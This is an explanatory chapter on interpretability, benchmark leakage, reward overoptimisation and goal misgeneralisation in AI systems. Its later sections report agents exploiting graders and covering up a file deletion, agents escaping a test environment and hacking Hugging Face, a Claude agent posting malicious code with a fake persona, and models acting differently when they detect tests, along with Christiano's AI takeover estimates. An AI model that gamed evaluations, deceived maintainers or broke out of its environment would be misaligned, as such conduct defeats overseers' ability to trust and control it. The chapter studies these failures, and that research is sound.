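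AlphaZero also learned to favor different moves in different training runs, even with the same training method. In one common opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one reply a probability of at least 85%, and the other two gave the alternative at least 88%.

These findings are all correlations, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that always accompanies it. This is hard to test by intervention, because changing one fact about a chess position usually changes others, and changing the activations directly may put the network in a state that no real position produces.

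### Teaching grandmasters something new

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people might not have. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations of a game. The researchers took the continuation it chose and some worse ones, and looked for a direction in the network along which the activations were higher at each step of the better continuation. They kept the number of activations involved in this direction as small as possible.

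They then filtered the directions in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They trained an early version of AlphaZero on example positions for a concept and checked whether it chose the final version's moves more often in new examples. Only versions that had agreed on fewer than 20% of the moves could serve as students. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Novelty.** They kept a concept if they could reconstruct its direction better from the network's activations in AlphaZero's games than from its activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

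The novelty test compares how well AlphaZero's games and human games account for a direction, so it can't establish that no person has the corresponding idea. At one of the two layers used, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions and human games spanned 7,857, a difference of only 5%.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being told what the concepts were.

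| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. On that concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two.

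The results are encouraging but don't establish that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The study also had no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

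### Addition on a clock

Finding a concept in a network does not show how the network computes its answer. In small networks, researchers have sometimes worked out the whole procedure. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 112 + 3 is 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4.

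It learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Addition modulo 7 works the same way on the seven-position clock in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), where each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 3 and 6, the procedure is:

1. Turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle, which gives (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6.
2. Combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using

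$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B = -0.56 + 0.34 = -0.22$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B = 0.27 + 0.70 = 0.97$$

3. Score every possible answer, with angle $C$, by $\cos(A+B-C)$. This is 1 for the correct answer and lower for the others.

Step 2 gives the position of 2 on the clock, which is right because 9 − 7 = 2. But the neighbouring answers also score fairly well, so the network adds the scores from several circles with different step sizes. The second circle in the table has steps twice as large.

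| Possible answer | One circle | Two circles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 |

With 113 numbers, two wrong answers score 0.998 on any single circle, so adding circles matters much more. The trained network used five.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. Five cosine terms explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with those terms lowered the test error. Removing the five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. People don't add this way, but the network's answers are almost always right. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different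 training settings produced different circuits for the same task.

### Grokking

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it still failed on most of the rest. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed change from memorised answers to a general rule is called grokking.

The network itself changed more gradually than its test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would perform using only the five key frequencies, and found that this performance improved steadily long before test accuracy jumped. They divide training into memorisation, formation of the circular procedure, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes the memorised answers. Test accuracy rises during the cleanup because the memorised answers had been adding noise to the general procedure's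 output, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains.

Networks usually learn shared patterns first and exceptions later, so grokking seems to reverse the normal order. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that in grokking, the general rule needs features that the network doesn't have when it first fits the training data. Until the network represents the numbers as points on circles, different sums probably have little in common for gradient descent to reinforce, and storing each answer separately is easier.

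Weight decay can then favour the rule because one mechanism serves every training pair, while each stored answer needs weights of its own. The model with shared and private weights gives a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a shared feature has size 0.1, each example's private feature has size 1, and every example needs a total output of 1. With $n$ examples, the solution with the smallest squared weights gets a share of

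$$\frac{n}{n+100}$$

of each output from the shared feature. That is 17% with 20 examples and 97% with 3,831, the number of pairs in the network's training set. More data therefore favours the rule, even when it is expensive to represent. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) notes that networks trained on a larger fraction of the pairs generalise without the usual delay.

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation, but they cite Thilak and colleagues, who argue that the optimiser alone can also cause it. The delay isn't inevitable, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes shortening it by restricting the network's design so that it has less freedom to memorise.

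### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined addition in a much larger network, the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit exactly, using the fact that adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these determine the answer, because a sum between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 must be 95.

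When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This is probably because it learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to add by getting answers right. Its explanation was therefore poor evidence of the procedure it had used, even though the answer was correct.

The finding has some uncertainty because the researchers traced the paths in a more interpretable stand-in that only approximates the original network. They reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

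### Sparse autoencoders

The stand-in's features came from a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, which split a layer's activations into a large set of candidate features. A sparse autoencoder learns directions $d_i$ and, for each input, strengths $f_i$ that can't be negative. It minimises

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term makes the features add up to the original activations, and the second, a penalty, keeps most feature strengths at or near zero. If superposition has packed many features into fewer dimensions, the penalty helps to separate them. For example, three directions of length 1, evenly spaced around a circle, cancel out when added in equal amounts. An activation of length 2 along the second direction could therefore have strengths (0, 2, 0) or (1, 3, 1). These add up to 2 and 5, so the penalty selects (0, 2, 0).

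Many of the resulting features look like human concepts, and some affect the network's behaviour. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When they amplified it, the model's responses kept mentioning the bridge. But individual examples don't show how well the whole set of features describes a network, and systematic tests have been less favourable.

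Tiwari and colleagues summarise several studies that found weaknesses in sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes built on sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Makelov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features could give weaker control over behaviour than features learned from labelled examples. Chaudhary and Geiger found that the features were poor at separating facts that should be independently adjustable. Ma and colleagues found that features that seemed related to reasoning often just reflected particular words.

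The comparison with probes is partly unfair to sparse autoencoders, since only the probe gets labelled examples of the concept. If researchers already know which concept they are looking for, a simple probe is the sensible first choice. Sparse autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, but researchers have to test whether the name they give a feature is right and whether the network uses that feature.

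Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to examine a probe. They told Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and took a probe that reads truth from its activations. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The two lists of 100 top features had only 12 in common. Removing features reversed the model's answer at these rates:

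| Features removed | Answers reversed |
| --- | --- |
| 16 on both lists | 13% |
| 54 on both lists | 27% |
| On the probe's list only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The features on both lists had an advantage because the researchers had selected them partly for their effect on the answer. On held-out statements the difference was smaller, at 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for those on the probe's list alone. Part of the mismatch comes from ignoring how strongly each feature is active. A feature with a probe weight of 3 contributes nothing if its strength is 0, while one with a weight of 0.5 and a strength of 4 contributes 2. Choosing features by both weight and strength raised the share of reversed answers from 6.1% to 17.6%.

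### The same output from a disordered network

Naming a network's features is harder if the network has spread one concept over many unrelated parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that ordinary training tends to split a single regularity into separate pieces (fracturing) and to mix those pieces with unrelated functions (entanglement).

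A network can compute $y = 2x$ with a single weight of 2. Another can use one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, each with a weight of 2. Their outputs are identical, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. But changing the rule to $y = 3x$ takes one adjustment in the first network and two in the second. If only one of those two is made, the function has different slopes for positive and negative inputs. If the unit for positive inputs also feeds another output, adjusting that unit changes the other output too. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this more generally as two representations that agree on observed data but respond differently to interventions.

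The main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues trained others by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. Changing a single weight in the evolved networks often altered the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the skull's mouth, whereas doing so in the trained networks tended to distort the picture in less meaningful ways.

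This shows that networks with the same output can be organised very differently inside, but not how common or harmful the disorder is in large models. The evolved networks were also shaped by a long series of human choices, so the comparison doesn't show that gradient descent caused the disorder. Drawing one picture doesn't test generalisation to new examples either. Gradient descent can produce orderly procedures, as it did with modular addition, at least when the task is small and weight decay removes the memorised answers.

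A network can also look disordered because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. Networks that had learned to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use almost every frequency, while networks that added needed only a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the multiplying networks were turning multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 6 equal to $3^3$ and 4 equal to $3^4$. Multiplying 6 by 4 then means adding the exponents to get $3^7$, which equals 3 because the powers repeat after six steps. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, the frequencies fit the same clock pattern as in addition.

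## Overfitting to benchmarks and to learned rewards

A test score is a good estimate of true risk only if nobody used the test examples to choose the model. Researchers rarely meet this condition fully, because they compare many models on one public test set and keep the one with the best score. Choosing this way fits the model a little to the test set, even if no test examples enter the training data.

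### How a test set wears out

Suppose $k$ models all have the same true accuracy $p$ and take the same test of $n$ questions. Their scores differ only by luck. If their errors are independent, the best score is on average about

$$p + a_k\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $a_k$ is the expected value of the largest of $k$ standard normal numbers. It is 1.54 for 10 models, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The table uses a true accuracy of 80%.

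| Models compared | Best score, 1,000 questions | Best score, 10,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.2% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.1% | 81.3% |

On new questions the winner would score 80%, like all the others. The effect grows slowly with $k$, since $a_k$ is never more than $\sqrt{2\ln k}$. It's also smaller when models fail on the same questions. If the results of any two models have a correlation of 0.75, the winner's lead from chance is half as large as it would be with uncorrelated results.

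People can raise their test scores further by using earlier scores to design the next submission. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions, someone could submit 100 sets of random answers, reverse every answer in the sets that score below 50%, and take a majority vote. The sets would then average 51.3%, and the vote would score about 60%, compared with about 54% for the best single set. The vote and the individual sets would all still average 50% on new questions.

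### Rebuilt test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, so there was good reason to expect substantial overfitting to both test sets. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set than on the original, and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet one.

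With $\hat{R}$ for test error and $R$ for true risk, the rise in error has three parts:

$$\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}} = (R_{\text{old}} - \hat{R}_{\text{old}}) + (R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{old}}) + (\hat{R}_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}})$$

The first part is overfitting to the old test set, the second is a difference between the two sources of images, and the third is sampling error, which is only about one point for 10,000 images.

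The newest networks lost the least accuracy on the new tests. If overfitting to the test set were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

A simple difference in difficulty fits these numbers well. Recht and colleagues suggest a model in which a network has a skill $s$ and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The network's accuracy is then

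$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$. If the new images are harder but equally varied, every network loses the same amount inside the brackets. Subtracting 0.45 gives the last column.

| CIFAR-10 model | Old test | New test | Old test, 0.45 subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
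| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Random features (not deep) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 73.0% |

Direct evidence also shows that small choices in collecting the images matter this much. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of crowdworkers who agreed that each image belonged to its class. This share averaged 73% in the main new test set, where accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old test. In a version made from the images with the most agreement, it averaged 93%, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test.

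They acknowledge that their results don't rule out every kind of test-set overfitting, since tuning could have inflated all the scores by a similar amount without changing the ranking. But the results are evidence against the idea that years of apparent progress existed only on the test set.

### Leaked questions

Language models have a more direct problem, because developers train them on text from across the web, where people also post test questions. A model can memorise the answers, as it can other training text.

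*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this in four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a different test question as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question and its reference answer, ignoring case and spacing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

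They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions marked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The second score understates ability, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7, but it could probably write more than 4% of those programs without having seen them. The method can also miss leaks, because a model may have trained on questions that it doesn't recite.

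Rewording the questions is another way to check. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found signs of leakage in 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. On 100 questions, six models lost an average of 7 points when the wording became less direct. For coding agents, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. As with the rebuilt image tests, part of the drop may occur only because the new version is harder.

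Overfitting is harder to dispute when a model lists hidden-test rules that were missing from its instructions. One task was to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and a hidden test checked that each voice stayed within a certain range. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro included all four ranges, though the instructions didn't mention them. Across 66 tasks, an automatic judge found at least one such rule in 52% for this model and 9% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it. That result is harder to attribute to an informed guess than a single match on vocal ranges, which are in textbooks.

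*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites work showing that leakage affects some models more than others, and that inflated scores don't necessarily change the order of a leaderboard. It also notes that recent publication alone doesn't make a test clean, because new pages can repeat old material.

Benchmarks can fail for other reasons at the same time. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage and faulty tests as reasons for dropping a software-repair benchmark that the company had released 18 months earlier. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the differences between neighbouring agents in its top ten were smaller than the errors in its tests. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on a cleaner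 subset of the questions. This would help readers decide how much to discount a score, but it wouldn't fix an overused benchmark.

### Training on a learned reward

A benchmark score becomes inflated when people select for it. The same thing happens inside training when developers optimise a model against a learned score. No formula says how helpful an answer is, so developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ such that

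$$\Pr(\text{people prefer } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, for example, people should prefer the first 73% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read. Developers either train the language model to produce high-scoring answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or generate $n$ answers and keep the highest-scoring one (best-of-$n$).

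Suppose the learned score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. As in the leaderboard calculation, choosing the highest score favors answers the reward model overrates, so the best-scoring of 100 answers has an average learned score of 3.5 but an average true quality of only 1.8. With 10,000 answers, the averages are 5.4 and 2.7, so choosing from more answers widens the gap but still improves true quality.

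True quality falls only if the reward model's errors get worse among the highest-scoring answers. Suppose the true value of an answer of $x$ hundred words is $6x - x^2$. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are worth 5, 8 and 9, so a reward model trained on answers of these lengths can learn that longer is better. As optimisation makes answers longer, the learned score keeps rising, but the true value falls back to 8 at 400 words and to zero at 600. Length is a shortcut feature here, and optimisation itself causes the distribution shift that makes it unreliable. A test on held-out answers of the same lengths as the training data would not reveal the problem.

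Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall. Having people judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its judgments as the truth ("gold" scores) and trained smaller reward models on them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold scores.

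They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new model $\pi$ and the original $\pi_0$. This is the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over the new model's answers $y$. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 for the best of 100. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d)$$

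The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak at $n \approx 1{,}400$ and return to its starting value at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

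Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than guessing. Penalizing the KL divergence acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

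Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much human data can help. In their model, qualities are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average improvement from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people showed similarly slow growth. For the smallest reward models, the data could not distinguish this square-root law from plain logarithmic growth. All three studies use a model as the judge, so none of them directly measures what people would have preferred.

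### Exploiting a faulty grader

Many tasks need no reward model because a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code, but these checks can still have loopholes. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole to complete a task without showing the ability it was meant to measure, and scores such runs as zero. Agents most often did this by looking up solutions on the internet.

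The security company Gray Swan measured how often current models do this, as Faisal (2026) describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. It ran each model through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

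This range among current models suggests developers can do a lot about the behaviour. But low rates on a test are weaker evidence if models can tell they are being tested. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes a model that kept referring to a "grader" in its reasoning, even on tasks that had none.

Cheating learned in training may also lead to other bad behavior. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. It also reports that in July OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

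### A correct reward and the wrong goal

Training can go wrong even if the reward is right every time. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that were rewarded only for getting the coin, and were trained on levels where it was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles competently.

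This is called goal misgeneralisation. "Get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward in training, much as shape and location both separated the stars from the moons in the toy problem of Geirhos and colleagues. The reward had no errors or loopholes. In the new levels, the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue a different goal, whereas a classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong answer.

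More varied training reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to go for the coin after further training in the new levels, without any information about reward there. Both remedies require levels in which the two goals require different behavior. It's easy to think of moving the coin in a game, but nobody has a list of all the goals that would have earned a general-purpose assistant the same reward.

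### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). Field reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, are concerned because training rewards a system for getting a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people, and because systems are learning to game the grading.

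Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his estimate of the risk over the next three years as "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reports his estimate for the coming year in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

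The experiments support the first step of this argument well. People can't directly reward a system for being helpful, only for what a person, a reward model or a program scores as helpful. Optimising harder against a fixed learned score eventually lowered true quality, and the limit that Aouad and colleagues derived suggests that collecting more human judgments raises the ceiling on true quality only slowly. The problem could grow as systems take on work that people can't check, because people's judgments would then contain more errors for the systems to exploit.

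There is also some evidence that systems will act against people to get a score. Christiano described a safety evaluation in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site and invented a second user to persuade the human maintainers to accept it. Testing may not reliably catch such behaviour. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's point that systems can recognise a test and adjust to what they infer the evaluator wants. Good scores on a safety test would then be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, much like good scores on a leaked benchmark.

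Getting from there to a takeover would require much more. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, overoptimisation made answers worse but did not produce a system with plans of its own. Answer quality declined smoothly and predictably, so developers could stop optimising before the decline began. Language models with 6 billion parameters did not overoptimise more than models with 1.2 billion, though both are tiny by current standards. The CoinRun agents had a wrong goal only in the sense that they ran to the wrong place, and training on slightly more varied levels fixed this. Some of the strongest models in Gray Swan's test hacked rewards the least, which would be hard to explain if reward hacking were an unavoidable result of training on scores.

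These objections weaken the case for treating a takeover as the normal outcome of training on rewards, but they don't remove the risk. To stop at the peak of the curve, a developer needs an independent measure of true quality. Gao and colleagues had one because they built the judge themselves. The 10% and 50% figures are Christiano's judgment rather than results of these experiments, and they also depend on how capable systems become, whether they keep goals over long periods, and whether people notice in time.
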